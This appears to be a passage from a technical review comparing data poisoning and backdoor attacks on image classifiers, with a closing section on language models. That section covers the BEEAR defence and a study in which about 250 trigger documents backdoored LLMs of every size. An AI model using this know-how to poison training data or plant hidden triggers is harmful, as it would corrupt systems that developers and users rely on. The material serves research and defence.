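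Published success rates depend heavily on test conditions. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2021) ran several poisoning and backdoor attacks under common conditions and found them highly sensitive to the setup. This benchmark predates LPS, COMBAT, SAPA and A3FL. *Sharpness-Aware Data Poisoning Attack* cites it for the findings that many attacks lose their effect when the victim changes the training algorithm, and that a different number of epochs or learning-rate schedule can also break them.

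He et al. encountered the problem too. Their success rate for gradient matching was lower than in the original paper, which they attribute to training the victim for 160 epochs instead of 40. The label-consistent attack, which perturbs images before adding a trigger, succeeded on only 2.7% of triggered images in their experiments with 1% poison. Huynh et al. measured a success rate of 65.69% with 5% poison, and the paper that introduced the attack reported more than 50% for half of the CIFAR-10 classes with only 0.15% poison.

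He and colleagues say the figure is low because the attack was meant for fine-tuning. However, its inventors also trained victim models from scratch. A more likely cause is that He and colleagues allowed only faint changes to the training images, while the attack normally uses a visible trigger. Comparing attacks under one set of rules can therefore disadvantage an attack designed for other rules.

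Some of the best evidence about robustness comes from the SAPA paper's tests, which varied either the victim's training or its network. The poison, made on a ResNet-18, changed 1% of the CIFAR-10 images by up to 16/255 per pixel. The changes to training included Cut-Out, which hides random squares of each training image, Mix-Up, which trains on blends of two images, and SAM, the training method from which SAPA takes its weight change.

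| Victim | Sleeper Agent | SAPA |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ordinary training | 91.8% | 97.1% |
| ResNet-18, Cut-Out | 97.8% | 100.0% |
| ResNet-18, SAM | 79.9% | 85.3% |
| ResNet-18, Mix-Up | 69.7% | 76.5% |
| MobileNetV2 | 30.2% | 37.6% |
| VGG11 | 31.9% | 37.4% |
| Vision transformer | 24.7% | 26.3% |

SAPA leads in every row, usually by five to seven points. But it loses about 60 points or more when the attack is transferred to a different network, and optimising for the worst nearby weights recovers only a small part of that loss.

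The gain was larger on CIFAR-100, from 58.3% to 72.4% on a ResNet-18 with the same limits. SAPA also kept its lead when the victim trained for 500 epochs or used a cyclic learning rate. Ensembles of surrogates eventually reached comparable success rates but needed far more computing time.

Transfer can also depend more on the surrogate than on whether it matches the victim. Lu and colleagues found that TGDA poison made on a convolutional network lowered logistic regression's accuracy by 3.22 points, more than poison made on logistic regression itself. Poison made on logistic regression lowered the convolutional network's accuracy by only 0.27 points. An attacker who tests only one surrogate and one victim, as in the main LPS experiments, cannot detect such differences.

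### Benchmarks and assumptions

A benchmark that applies one procedure to many attacks makes them easier to compare. *BackdoorBench* does this for image classifiers, but its evaluation of LPS would not be fully independent, because Baoyuan Wu co-wrote both papers. *BackFed* (2025) is a standardised benchmark for backdoor attacks in federated learning, the setting A3FL targets. Surveys do not replace such tests. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025), for example, summarises A3FL's argument that fixed triggers often fail as the shared model changes, but does not test it.

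Outside researchers have examined I-BAU more than most of the attacks, but the two later papers that tested it report conflicting results on how well it works against SIG.

Even a fair benchmark may assume an attacker with more knowledge or data than a real one has. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) notes that clean-label attacks typically need more elaborate optimisation, greater knowledge of the model, or surrogate data. *Wicked Oddities* (2024) criticises earlier sample-selection methods for needing the entire labelled training set. It studies an attacker who supplies images only for the target class, such as one person's photographs for a face-recognition system, and does not know the other classes or the victim model.

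LPS could not run as published if the attacker lacked data from some classes, because its surrogate trains on all of them. COMBAT's generator also learns from images of every class. *Wicked Oddities* reports that choosing which samples to poison still improves clean-label attacks under this restriction, so effective selection does not require a min-max game over the full dataset.

### Large language models

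No one appears to have published a test of min-max data poisoning on a large language model. LPS, COMBAT and A3FL were developed for image classifiers, and He and colleagues leave text to future work. Koh and colleagues did poison text, but the models they attacked were linear classifiers. SAILS targets large language models but doesn't use a min-max game.

*BEEAR* (Zeng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) adapts the I-BAU defence to language models. It searches for one shared perturbation of the model's internal representations that brings out the unwanted behaviour, then trains the model to behave safely even when that perturbation is applied.

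The best-known recent result on poisoning language models did not require optimising the poisoned text. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on text that included documents with a fixed trigger phrase followed by gibberish. About 250 of these documents made models of every size produce gibberish after the phrase, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The attack did not work reliably with 100 documents.

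Lu and colleagues found a different pattern for two older indiscriminate attacks, which became weaker as the training set grew, even though poison stayed at 3% of it. The attacks' different goals probably explain the contrast. An indiscriminate attacker has to change how a model handles ordinary inputs, and each additional clean example counteracts that change. A rare trigger phrase almost never appears in clean text, so more clean text does little to weaken the backdoor.

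The language-model attacker also had more freedom than a clean-label attacker. Souly and colleagues could write both the trigger and the output that should follow it, which is comparable to changing a label, and their documents did not have to resemble an original. Under these conditions, better selection would help little. Halving the number of documents would save 125 pages of text, while LPS would require training a surrogate on the whole dataset for 15 epochs.

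The image results also do not suggest that selection would make an attack with too few documents succeed. At its lowest poisoning ratio, LPS made almost no difference to most of the attacks. But the comparison is loose, because Zhu and colleagues did not vary dataset size while keeping the number of poisoned images fixed. Their experiments cannot show whether an image backdoor depends on the number of poisoned examples, as in the language models, or on their share of the data.
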